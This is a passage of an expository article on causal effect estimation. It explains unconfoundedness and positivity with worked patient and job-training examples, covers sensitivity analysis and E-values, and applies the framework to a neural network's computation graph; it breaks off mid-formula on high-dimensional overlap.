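# Unconfoundedness and positivity in causal effect estimation, and what they mean for a neural network's own computation graph

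## Causal effects, causal graphs and networks as causal models

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies the effects of changing something, such as whether a drug raises the chance of recovery or a training programme raises earnings. The best way to find out is to run an experiment that assigns the drug at random. Often this isn't possible, and the investigator has only records of who took the drug and whether they recovered. Estimating an effect from such records requires two assumptions. Unconfoundedness means, roughly, that no unrecorded common cause links the treatment with the outcome. Positivity means that every treatment occurs among every kind of person.

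Researchers now apply the same theory to artificial neural networks. The "treatment" is a change to the network's input or to an intermediate value it computes, and the "outcome" is its output. In a network, unconfoundedness is largely guaranteed, and most of the difficulty is with positivity. Explaining why requires a few tools first developed for estimating causal effects in people.

### Potential outcomes

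Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, starts from a population of units, which may be people, plots of land or laboratory equipment, and a treatment that each unit could receive. In a job-training programme, for example, T = 1 for a person who enrols and T = 0 for a person who does not, and the outcome Y is that person's later earnings. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), their earnings if they enrol, and Y(0), their earnings if they do not. The effect of the programme on that person is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). An effect is therefore always relative to an alternative, here not enrolling.

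Nobody ever sees both numbers for the same person. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A child who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. A light switch looks like an exception, since one can flick it and watch the room in both states, but that reading depends on assuming that the lamp would have stayed off if left alone. If it had been flickering all morning, the assumption would look poor. Holland calls reliance on this kind of stability the scientific solution to the problem. The statistical solution gives up on the individual and asks for the average treatment effect:

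E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E is the average over the population. The right-hand side is useful because we can estimate its two terms from different people. This average is the usual estimand, the exact quantity a study tries to find, as opposed to the procedure that estimates it.

We can use records to learn about potential outcomes only if two conditions hold, consistency and no interference (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*). Consistency means that a person's recorded outcome is their potential outcome under the treatment they actually received, or Y = Y(T). It fails when one label covers several different treatments. The standard example is obesity, defined as a body mass index above 30, because people reach that index by many routes, which may affect the heart differently. No interference means that one unit's outcome does not depend on another unit's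 treatment. Vaccines violate this condition, because a person's risk of infection depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated.

Even when both conditions hold, comparing the average earnings of those who enrolled with the average earnings of those who did not can be badly misleading. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows this with a well-known set of observational records on a job-training programme. In the plain comparison, participants earned $8,506 less than non-participants. But the two groups differed long before anyone enrolled, and a regression that also controls for everything else on record, including earlier earnings and unemployment, puts participants $1,068 ahead.

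### Graphs, interventions and adjustment

How the variables influence one another determines which of those differences matter, and a causal graph records this influence. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may directly influence the second. The arrows must not form a loop. Each variable also has a structural equation, which gives its value in terms of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that such an equation describes causation in one direction only. For example, if a disease causes a symptom, rearranging the equation does not mean that the symptom causes the disease.

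Three nodes are enough to cause trouble. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, take a drug T, recovery Y and gender Z, where gender influences both who takes the drug and who recovers:

Z = f_Z(U_Z)

T = f_T(Z, U_T)

Y = f_Y(T, Z, U_Y)

The U terms are the background factors, assumed to be independent of one another. Z is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome.

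An intervention, written do(T = 1), replaces the second equation with T = 1 and leaves the other two alone, which removes the arrow from Z to T in the graph. By contrast, looking only at the people who took the drug leaves the whole model unchanged. In the example with 700 patients, the difference between these two operations is big enough to flip the sign of the answer.

| Recovery rate | Took the drug | Did not take it |
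|---|---|---|
| Men | 93% of 87 | 87% of 270 |
| Women | 73% of 263 | 69% of 80 |
| Everyone | 78% of 350 | 83% of 350 |

In the bottom row the drug looks harmful: E[Y | T = 1] is five points below E[Y | T = 0]. Yet the takers did better among the men, and they did better among the women. The reversal arises because women in this example recover less often with or without the drug, and they make up three quarters of the takers and under a quarter of the others. (The totals match a real comparison of two kidney-stone procedures from 1986, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* uses to teach the same reversal.)

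E[Y | do(T = 1)] is the recovery rate we would expect if all 700 people took the drug. The proportions of men and women would stay the same, since the drug doesn't change anyone's gender. The recovery rates among men and women who take the drug would also stay the same, because the intervention doesn't change the equation for Y. The overall recovery rate would therefore be 0.93 × 357/700 + 0.73 × 343/700 = 0.832. The same calculation for withholding the drug from everyone gives 0.782, so the drug raises the recovery rate by five percentage points.

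In general form this is the adjustment formula:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σ_z E[Y | T = t, Z = z] P(Z = z)

The ordinary conditional mean E[Y | T = t] averages the same group rates as adjustment does, but weights them by P(z | t), the mix of people who received treatment t, instead of P(z), the mix in the whole population. When a coin toss assigns the treatment, the two mixes are the same apart from sampling noise, so a randomised experiment doesn't need adjustment. The left-hand side is the mean potential outcome, E[Y(t)]. Pearl defines Y(t) for a given unit as the value of Y that the equations produce once T = t has replaced the equation for T.

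The formula gives the right answer only if Z is a suitable set of variables, and we can compute it only if both treatments occur at every value of Z. These requirements are unconfoundedness and positivity, and both still need exact definitions. Pearl's back-door criterion is a graphical test for the choice of Z. A set of variables passes if it contains no direct or indirect effect of the treatment T and blocks every path between T and Y that has an arrow pointing into T. Such paths carry association but no influence of T. A set blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that at least one of the path's arrows points away from. It also blocks a path if two of the path's arrows point into the same variable and the set contains neither that variable nor any of its effects.

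The head-to-head case is surprising because holding such a variable fixed creates an association that was absent before. For example, two fair coins are independent, but if we know that at least one shows tails and we see heads on the first, the second must be tails.

The criterion can be met without measuring every confounder. Suppose socioeconomic status affects who takes a drug, and affects recovery only through body weight. Then adjusting for weight is enough, even if socioeconomic status was never recorded.

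### Identification and estimation

The same 700 records also fit a different causal graph, in which Z is blood pressure (high or low) measured after treatment and the arrow runs from T to Z. Z is then an effect of the drug, so the back-door criterion excludes it. No back-door path remains, so the effect is the unadjusted difference in the bottom row of the table, minus five points. The two graphs fit the data equally well but lead to opposite decisions about prescribing the drug, and more patients from the same source, however many, would not show which graph is right.

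This is a failure of identification. In Pearl's definition, a quantity is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of observed data also give the same value for it. Unlimited data, combined with the assumptions, would then be enough to determine the quantity. In the drug example, the data were enough only when combined with the direction of one arrow. More generally, Pearl says that every causal conclusion from observational data depends on some causal assumption that those data cannot test.

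Estimation is a separate problem, which concerns how close a finite sample gets to the quantity being estimated. The adjusted figure of $1,068 for the training programme has a standard error of $554, so even if the recorded covariates suffice and the regression has the right form, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to about $2,150. More participants would narrow that range but would not remove bias from an unrecorded confounder.

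### A network as a causal model

A trained neural network is a sequence of arithmetic operations whose constants, the weights, come from fitting data. The numbers it computes between input and output are its activations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network with two hidden layers as a set of structural equations. With a hat added to the output, they are:

H₁ = f₁(X)

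H₂ = f₂(H₁)

Ŷ = f₃(H₂)

The input X is the only variable that comes from outside the network. There are no background terms, so a given input determines everything downstream. In the drug example, f_Y stood for unknown biology, but here anyone who has the weights can write out f₁, f₂ and f₃ in full. The causal graph is the computation graph, the graph of the model's own operations. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) translates a network into a causal model in the same way, neuron by neuron, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses one notation for both networks and symbolic programs.

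As a toy example, a network takes a pair of numbers (X₁, X₂) as input. The first layer computes A = max(0, X₁ + X₂) and B = max(0, X₁ − X₂), the second computes C = max(0, 2A − B), and the output is Ŷ = C − 1. The input (3, 1) gives A = 4, B = 2, C = 6 and Ŷ = 5. The intervention do(B = 0) replaces the equation for B with B = 0. A is still 4, but C becomes 8 and Ŷ becomes 7, so the effect of the intervention on Ŷ is +2 for this input. The effect is zero for the input (1, 3), because B is already 0.

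An intervention can also replace an equation with something other than a constant. Asiaee's examples include replacing a group of units with a simpler function and copying in an activation's value from another run (activation patching).

The unit here is the input, and we can observe both of its potential outcomes by running the network twice. Holland's light switch example needed the assumption that nothing else had changed between flicks, which a network with frozen weights and deterministic arithmetic satisfies by design. If a language model picks its next word at random, we can treat the random draw as a second outside variable or take the word probabilities as the output. Consistency also holds because do(B = 0) specifies exactly one operation, and there is no interference between inputs as long as the network processes each one separately.

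The remaining difficulty is mostly sampling. An average effect is defined over a population of inputs, which is why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the causal model as the network together with a distribution of inputs. If the distribution changes, the average may change even though the weights stay the same. In practice the average is estimated from a sample of inputs, so it has some error. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs are enough to estimate the average of a score between 0 and 1 to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, that is 738 runs for a margin of 0.05 and about 18,400 for a margin of 0.01.

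Knowing individual effects is not the same as explaining the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that for common questions about how a network works, several incompatible explanations can fit equally well, and that better error bars on each would not decide between them. This is again an identification problem, but it concerns the explanation rather than the effect of one specified intervention.

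Y is the real quantity, such as a person's earnings, and Ŷ is the model's prediction of it. The causes of Y are in the data-generating graph, which is the causal graph of the real process behind the records, while the causes of Ŷ are in the computation graph. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a language model's computation graph as a causal graph, but explicitly does not claim that networks form causal models of their training data.

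In the training-programme example, the unadjusted regression of earnings on enrolment is a network with just one input, one weight and one constant. Changing the input from 0 to 1 lowers Ŷ by $8,506. That is the exact causal effect of the input on Ŷ, but it has the wrong sign as an estimate of the programme's effect on Y if the adjusted figure is even roughly correct.

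## What unconfoundedness requires

The adjustment formula gives the right answer only if, within each level of the covariates, the treated and the untreated are comparable. Unconfoundedness states exactly what "comparable" means:

{Y(0), Y(1)} ⟂ T | X

Here X is the set of recorded covariates, ⟂ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The condition means that among patients with the same covariates, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help predict how anyone would fare with or without it. Suppose doctors decide whom to treat using the patient's chart and factors unrelated to recovery, such as whether the drug was in stock that day. The condition holds if X contains everything on the chart. It fails if doctors also consider how frail a patient looks, and frailty affects recovery but isn't recorded.

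### A worked example

Suppose 500 patients have severe disease and 500 have mild disease. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

| Recovery rate | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% of 400 | 40% of 100 |
| Mild | 90% of 100 | 80% of 400 |
| Everyone | 58% of 500 | 72% of 500 |

The raw comparison is 0.58 − 0.72 = −0.14, so the treatment looks harmful. Adjusting for severity gives

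(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) − (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10

To see where the assumption comes in, follow the derivation of the first term, the recovery rate if everyone received the treatment:

E[Y(1)] = Σ_x E[Y(1) | X = x] P(X = x)

= Σ_x E[Y(1) | T = 1, X = x] P(X = x)

= Σ_x E[Y | T = 1, X = x] P(X = x)

The first line holds because an overall average is a weighted average of group averages. The second line uses unconfoundedness to let the treated patients at each severity stand in for all patients at that severity. This step also requires positivity, meaning that some patients at each severity are treated. The third line uses consistency, since a treated patient's recorded outcome is Y(1).

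Of the 400 treated severe patients, 50% recovered. The records don't show how the 100 untreated severe patients would have done with treatment, and the second line assigns them 50% as well. The same step for Y(0) assigns the 400 treated severe patients a 40% recovery rate without treatment. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) describes causal estimation as a missing data problem, and here 1,000 of the 2,000 potential outcomes are missing.

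The raw comparison needs the same independence to hold without conditioning on any covariates, and this assumption fails badly here. Without treatment, the treated group would have recovered at a rate of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48, compared with 0.72 for the untreated patients. The raw difference is therefore the effect, +0.10, minus the 0.24 gap between these two rates.

### Independence, randomisation and the back-door criterion

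Unconfoundedness concerns whether the treatment T is independent of the potential outcomes, not whether it is independent of the observed outcome Y. Among the severe patients, the two potential outcomes are independent of T, but Y is not, because T determines which of the two is recorded. If the treatment works, the treated therefore recover more often. T and Y can also be independent even when the treatment has an effect. If the doctors had treated 62.5% of the severe patients and 37.5% of the mild ones, the treated and untreated groups would both have recovered at a rate of 65%, even though the treatment still added ten percentage points at each severity.

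Randomisation is one way to make the condition true, and with a fair coin it holds without any covariates. A trial that used a coin weighted 80:20 towards treatment for severe patients and 20:80 for mild ones would produce the table above, and the condition would hold only given severity. Hospital records could look exactly the same. But as Rosenbaum and Rubin explain, in a properly recorded trial we know that X includes everything that both guided the assignment and might be related to the outcome, while in a non-randomised study we usually don't know this.

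The back-door criterion is a graphical test for unconfoundedness, which is a property of a probability distribution. If a set of covariates X passes the test on the correct graph, then Y(t) ⟂ T | X for each treatment value t. *Confounder selection via iterative graph expansion* (2023) defines unconfoundedness this way, with a separate condition for each t. This definition is slightly weaker than the joint version but enough for average effects.

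Unconfoundedness can also hold where no suitable graph exists. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from forestry, where the volumes of neighbouring trees are associated but neither causes the other. In a simplified version with four covariates, no loop-free graph of arrows among the covariates can reproduce the pattern of association. But the treatment depends only on recorded covariates and chance, so adjusting for those covariates is enough to remove confounding.

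### Ignorability and strong ignorability

The idea goes back to Rubin's *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects* (1978), which examined when an analysis can leave out the process that assigned the treatments. Rubin called the process ignorable if it is a known probabilistic function of recorded values. Otherwise the analyst has to model it, and the conclusions become sensitive to that model.

Five years later Rosenbaum and Rubin joined the independence condition with positivity, 0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1, and called the pair strong ignorability. Strong ignorability implies ignorability in the 1978 sense, but the reverse is not true. One reason is that "recorded values" can include outcomes. A trial that raises the odds of assigning whichever treatment has worked better so far is ignorable, even though its later assignments depend on earlier patients' potential outcomes. The terminology has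 never settled, and many authors use "ignorability" for the independence condition alone. Saarela et al. (2020) point out that "conditional exchangeability" has come to mean the same thing.

Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that if strong ignorability holds given X, it also holds given a single number, the propensity score P(T = 1 | X = x). This helps when there are many covariates, since twenty yes-or-no covariates already divide the patients into more than a million groups. But the propensity score balances only the covariates that go into it, so it doesn't adjust for a confounder that nobody recorded.

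### Why the records cannot test it

Suppose the treatment in the example has no effect on any patient's outcome. The 400 treated severe patients would then have recovered at a rate of 50% without it, and the 100 untreated ones would have recovered at 40% with it. This could happen if, at each severity, the doctors chose to treat patients with slightly better prospects. The records would be the same as before, so they are compatible with both an effect of +0.10 and an effect of zero, and the effect is not identified without assuming unconfoundedness.

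*When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) nevertheless proposes a statistical test for unmeasured confounding, and treats an insignificant result as a reason to accept unconfoundedness. Any such test needs a further assumption, because the two versions of the example differ only in outcomes that nobody observed. The result may also be insignificant only because the sample was too small.

### When adjusting for more variables makes things worse

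Adding covariates to a sufficient set can make it insufficient, so recording as many variables as possible and adjusting for all of them doesn't guarantee unconfoundedness. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, go through the main ways this happens and call the variables responsible "bad controls".

One kind is a mediator, a variable through which the treatment has its effect. Suppose a coin toss assigns a drug that works only by bringing down fever. By day three, the fever has gone in 80% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients. With or without the drug, 90% of patients whose fever has gone recover, compared with 40% of the others. Overall, 80% of the treated and 60% of the untreated recover, so the drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points. Adjusting for fever on day three gives an effect of zero. The coin toss made the two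 groups comparable, and the adjustment undoes this. Among patients whose fever has gone, the untreated ones got better from the fever unaided, but some of the treated ones needed the drug and would have had worse prospects without it.

A collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, is harder to spot because it can precede the treatment. Gorbach and colleagues discuss a study of whether very preterm birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes. The study included only mothers without diabetes. A mother's socioeconomic status may influence both preterm delivery and her own diabetes, and her genes may influence both her own diabetes and her child's. Among mothers without diabetes, those whose circumstances put them at high risk will tend to have more favourable genes. Restricting the study to these mothers therefore links preterm birth with the child's genetic risk, even if the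 two are unrelated among mothers in general. In an extreme numerical example with the same graph, the unadjusted comparison gives the true effect, 0.16, and adjusting for the collider reduces it to 0.06. (The paper prints both figures with a minus sign, but its probabilities imply a plus.)

Researchers long disputed how much this matters in practice. Rubin and Rosenbaum advised adjusting for essentially any variable that describes people before treatment, and Pearl objected that some of these variables are colliders. In *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, Ding and Miratrix (2014) calculated the bias for linear models in which the true effect is zero and every variable has a standard deviation of 1. When the correlation along each of the four arrows is 0.2, adjusting for the collider produces a spurious effect of only 0.0016, which rises to 0.0082 when the correlations are 0.3. If the two hidden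 causes are correlated at 0.2, leaving the collider out also causes bias, and adjusting for it reduces that bias by more than a quarter. Adjusting for the collider causes a large bias only when the correlations are very strong.

So Pearl was right that the advice can fail, but Ding and Miratrix give good reason to think that omitting a real confounder is usually the bigger danger. As a compromise, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends adjusting for the pre-treatment variables that directly or indirectly cause the treatment, the outcome or both, provided that some set of recorded variables is sufficient. This rule excludes the collider in the diabetes example if the mother's diabetes affects neither the timing of the birth nor the child's risk.

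### Sensitivity analysis and the E-value

Investigators who cannot rule out a hidden confounder can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong it would have to be to overturn their result. The method began with research on smoking. In 1958 the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied that such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the association, which they thought implausible. Geneticists later found a variant that affects both smoking and lung cancer, but two copies of it multiply the odds of cancer by only about 1.7 (Zhang and Small, 2026, *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*).

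The modern version of the argument involves two numbers for a hidden confounder U. RR_TU measures how unevenly U is spread: it is the largest ratio, over the levels of U, between how common that level is among the treated and among the untreated. RR_UY is the largest ratio between the outcome's probabilities at two levels of U, within either treatment group. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that U can inflate an observed risk ratio (the outcome's probability among the treated divided by its probability among the untreated) by at most the factor

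B = (RR_TU × RR_UY) / (RR_TU + RR_UY − 1)

U can be one variable or many, of any type. The proof assumes that adjusting for X and U together would remove all confounding, but *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) notes that this does not make the result less general, since U could be the potential outcomes themselves.

The E-value is the smallest value that the two ratios could share and still explain away the whole association. Setting both to E and B to the observed risk ratio RR gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

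E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, calculate the E-value for a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as breastfed ones, after adjustment for family income, birth weight and other covariates. The E-value is 3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9) = 7.26. The study had not recorded whether the mothers smoked. To account for the whole association, smoking would have to be associated with both feeding and death by risk ratios of about 7.3 each, or by a larger ratio with one if the other were smaller. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 1.8, which has an E-value of 3.0, so a weaker confounder, with risk ratios of about 3.0, could make the interval include 1.

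The patient example is much more fragile. For a difference between two adjusted risks, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* puts their ratio into the formula. Here the ratio is 0.70/0.60 = 1.17, which gives an E-value of 1.61. By the same measures, severity has a ratio of 4 with treatment and 2 with recovery. A second confounder considerably weaker than severity could therefore explain the entire benefit.

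These comparisons are essential because no E-value is large or small in itself. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 who did not, and found that the first group lived about 160 days longer. As Zhang and Small recount, a hidden factor would have needed to add about 100 days for the confidence interval to reach zero. An effect that large was plausible, because the comparison left out the stage of the disease and there was evidence that doctors had judged the vitamin C patients terminal much earlier in their illness. Randomised trials later found no benefit.

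VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, decline to set a cut-off for the E-value. They ask authors to name the likely confounders and compare the E-value with the associations of measured covariates. They were responding to a survey in which 33 of 87 articles gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence interval, which makes results look more robust than they are.

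### Whether the assumption is credible

People usually receive a treatment for a reason, many of those reasons also affect the outcome, and no dataset records all of them. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) therefore describes the assumptions behind standard observational methods as often untestable and unlikely to hold exactly. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* bars authors from using causal language about non-randomised data. Zhang and Small object that the ban only obscures what such studies are meant to find out.

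One reply is to look for situations in which chance largely determined who was exposed. In a 1987 study, Darrin Lehman and colleagues asked whether losing a spouse or child in a car crash causes depression four to seven years later. They included only crashes in which the driver was not at fault, because drivers who cause crashes may already be more prone to psychological problems. Of the bereaved, 31% reported persistent low mood, against 10% of matched controls, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 6 to 41 percentage points. A hidden difference of 6 points would make the result inconclusive, but it's hard to see what would cause even that much when the crash was someone else's fault. Zhang and Small contrast this with a study that linked caffeine in pregnancy to low birth weight. Its confidence interval began at a risk ratio of 1.1, and coffee drinkers may differ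 from other people in many ways. A later randomised trial that switched pregnant coffee drinkers to decaffeinated coffee found no effect on birth weight.

Negative control outcomes, which the treatment cannot have affected, offer a partial check. One example is the number of days each patient spent in hospital in the year before treatment. If treated and untreated patients of the same severity differ in that number, they differ in something besides severity, and the adjusted estimate is suspect. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, since a hidden confounder might affect recovery without affecting earlier hospital stays.

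The most cautious approach is to drop the assumption and report only what follows from the records alone. In the patient example, the missing potential outcomes could all be recoveries or all be failures. The recovery rate would be between 0.29 and 0.79 if everyone received the treatment, and between 0.36 and 0.86 if nobody did, so the effect is between −0.57 and +0.43. For the risk ratio, Sjölander's formula, reproduced in *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021), gives a range from 0.34 to 2.19. For a yes-or-no outcome, the bounds on the difference are always exactly one unit apart and always include zero, so we can never tell from them alone whether a treatment helps or harms. Narrower bounds require some assumption, though it can be weaker than unconfoundedness. For example, assuming that the treatment harms nobody shrinks the range to between 0 and +0.43.

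## What positivity requires

Unconfoundedness lets the treated patients at each severity stand in for the untreated ones, and the other way round. This works only if there are some of each. Positivity, also called overlap, is the assumption that there are. For a treatment that people either receive or don't, the condition is

0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x that occurs

The quantity in the middle is the propensity score. The treated and untreated groups can differ greatly in size, since scores of 0.8 and 0.01 both satisfy the condition. The condition applies only to covariate values that occur in the population.

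If no patient with covariates x could receive the treatment, the term E[Y(1) | T = 1, X = x] in the derivation for the patient example is undefined, because there are no treated patients with those covariates to average over.

When a treatment is continuous, such as a drug's dose, the probability of any exact value is zero, so positivity instead requires a conditional density f(t | x) > 0 for every dose t of interest and every x that occurs. This is harder to check than positivity for a yes-or-no treatment with a few covariates, where we can tabulate the records and look for empty cells. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) points out that a continuous variable always has more possible values than there are data points. Requiring a minimum density doesn't fully solve the problem, because densities depend on the unit of measurement, as *Feasible Dose-Response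 Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) notes. For example, doses spread evenly between 0 and 500 milligrams have a density of 0.002 per milligram, or 2 per gram.

### Structural and random violations

*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes two reasons a cell can be empty. A violation is structural if people with those characteristics cannot receive the treatment. For example, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, notes that under current guidelines patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs. A violation is random if the combination is possible but is missing from the sample by chance. If each severe patient has a 1% chance of going untreated, a hospital with 100 severe patients has a 37% chance of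 recording no untreated ones. With 1,000 severe patients, the chance is below one in 20,000.

Structural violations are therefore failures of identification, which more data cannot fix, while random ones are problems of estimation. We may not be able to tell from the data alone which kind we have. For example, Zivich and colleagues give an invented dataset of 246 people in which all 15 members of one group received the treatment. This violation could be structural or random, and we would need outside knowledge to determine which.

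Some structural violations also cast doubt on whether the causal question makes sense. The average effect of pregnancy on heart disease among everyone in the United States would include people who cannot become pregnant, and it's unclear what Y(1) would mean for them. *A First Course in Causal Inference* credits this point to King and Zeng.

Random violations can occur even in a randomised trial. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, considers a trial that randomises each patient to treatment or no treatment at ten successive times. This gives 1,024 possible treatment sequences, and the trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to bring the chance that some sequence has no patients below 1%.

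Investigators can at least check positivity against the records, unlike unconfoundedness, but they often don't. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 68% never mentioned positivity and 32% never mentioned unconfoundedness.

### When every severe patient receives the treatment

Now change the patient example so that doctors treat all 500 severe patients.

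| Recovery rate | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% of 500 | nobody |
| Mild | 90% of 100 | 80% of 400 |

Let u be the unknown rate at which the severe patients would have recovered without treatment. Then

E[Y(1)] = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

E[Y(0)] = 0.5 × u + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 + 0.5u

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = 0.30 − 0.5u

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the average effect is between −0.20 and +0.30.

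The range is half as wide as the one we get by dropping unconfoundedness, because here only the severe patients' outcomes without treatment are unknown. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) shows that for an outcome between 0 and 1, the width equals the share of the population whose propensity score is 0 or 1. The bounds can therefore exclude zero when that share is small. If severe patients made up 10% of the population instead of half, the effect would be between +0.04 and +0.14. These bounds still assume unconfoundedness.

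### Near-violations and inverse probability weighting

Suppose instead that 1% of the severe patients, five out of 500, go untreated, and two of the five recover. Positivity now holds, but only just. Inverse probability weighting, an alternative way to compute the adjusted means, makes the consequences easy to see. It weights each person by one over the probability of the treatment they actually received:

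E[Y(t)] = E[1(T = t) × Y / P(T = t | X)]

Here 1(T = t) equals 1 for people who received treatment t and 0 for everyone else. Each untreated mild patient has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the 400 of them represent all 500 mild patients. Each untreated severe patient has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. The estimated recovery rate without treatment is

(2 × 100 + 320 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 0.60

and the effect is +0.10, as in the original example. But if one more of the five had recovered, the rate would have been 0.70 and the effect zero. Even if the true recovery rate is 40%, three or more out of five will recover almost a third of the time.

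A cleverer estimator would not help much. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, give a lower limit, due to Hahn, on the variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in a large sample of n people without further assumptions about the outcomes:

(1/n) × E[ var(Y(1) | X)/π(X) + var(Y(0) | X)/(1 − π(X)) + (τ(X) − τ)² ]

π(X) is the propensity score, τ(X) is the average effect among people with covariates X, and τ is the overall average effect. With 20% of the severe patients untreated, as in the original example, the smallest achievable standard error is about 0.033. With 1% untreated it is about 0.11, which is larger than the effect itself.

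Analysts often cap the largest weights to stabilise the estimate. With a cap of 20, the five untreated severe patients would represent 100 people instead of 500. This lets some of the confounding back in, because severe patients would then make up a sixth of the weighted untreated group but half of the weighted treated group. The untreated recovery rate would be 440/600 = 0.73, and the treatment would appear to lower recovery by three percentage points. Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, simulated patients whose treatment could change from visit to visit and who rarely went untreated when in poor health. Even minor near-violations made the weighted estimates unstable, and aggressive capping added to the bias.

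A low effective sample size is a common warning sign. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, and is roughly the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. The 405 untreated patients have an effective sample size of about 20. But this check fails in the worst case. If every severe patient receives the treatment, the 400 untreated patients all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 400, the maximum possible. Hofstede (2026), in *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively*, develops a version designed for causal effects and finds that it cannot detect severe violations either.

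### Why regression hides the problem

Go back to the version in which every severe patient receives the treatment, and fit a linear regression of recovery on treatment and severity (S = 1 for severe patients):

predicted recovery = 0.8 + 0.1T − 0.4S

The equation fits all three recorded recovery rates exactly. The estimated effect is +0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.17, and nothing in the output indicates that everyone in half the population was treated.

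The equation predicts that 40% of severe patients would recover without treatment, but only because it assumes that treatment raises the recovery rate by the same ten percentage points for severe patients as for mild ones. If 80% of severe patients would have recovered without treatment, the true average effect would be −0.10, and the recorded data would be the same. The confidence interval is calculated as if the equation's form were correct, so it leaves out this uncertainty. Bonvini and colleagues describe such extrapolation as trading high variance for high bias.

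In this example, an analyst could expose the gap by adding an interaction term that lets the effect differ by severity, because the data would not determine its coefficient. But with dozens of covariates there may be thousands of empty cells, and analysts don't include every interaction. Flexible machine-learning methods still need assumptions. When Zivich and colleagues used a random forest to estimate propensity scores in their invented dataset, the result depended on the minimum number of people in each final group. With a minimum of ten, the forest filled the empty cell using data from other cells. With a minimum of five, it could produce a division by zero.

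Filling gaps in the data is sometimes reasonable. If a sample has treated people aged 54 and 56 but none aged 55, few would object to fitting a smooth curve between them. Predicting outcomes for patients with severe illness from the records of patients with mild illness requires a much stronger assumption.

### The tension between the two assumptions

Investigators worried about a hidden confounder usually try to record more covariates. But the more they know about each person, the better they can predict who receives the treatment, and positivity fails when they can predict this with certainty.

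Empty cells appear quickly as the number of covariates grows. In Hofstede's example, seven ordinary covariates, including income (three groups), age (five groups) and type of home (four types), define 4,320 kinds of people. A dataset would need at least 8,640 records to contain one treated and one untreated person of each kind.

A larger sample can fill those cells if people of every kind have a reasonable chance of each treatment. With many covariates, they often don't. Suppose half of all patients receive a treatment, and each of many yes-or-no traits is present in 60% of the treated and 40% of the untreated, independently of the other traits within each group. Each trait that is present multiplies the odds of treatment by 1.5, and each absent trait divides them by 1.5. With ten traits, a typical treated patient has six present and four absent, so the odds are 1.5² = 2.25 and the propensity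 score is 69%. With 100 traits, a typical treated patient has 60 present and 40 absent, so the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to one, even though no single trait predicts treatment well.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove a general result of this kind. They start from strict overlap, a stronger form of positivity that many modern estimators need, in which every propensity score lies between some constant η and 1 − η. If half the population receives the treatment, and the p covariates are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, then strict overlap implies

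average difference in covariate means ≤ √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p

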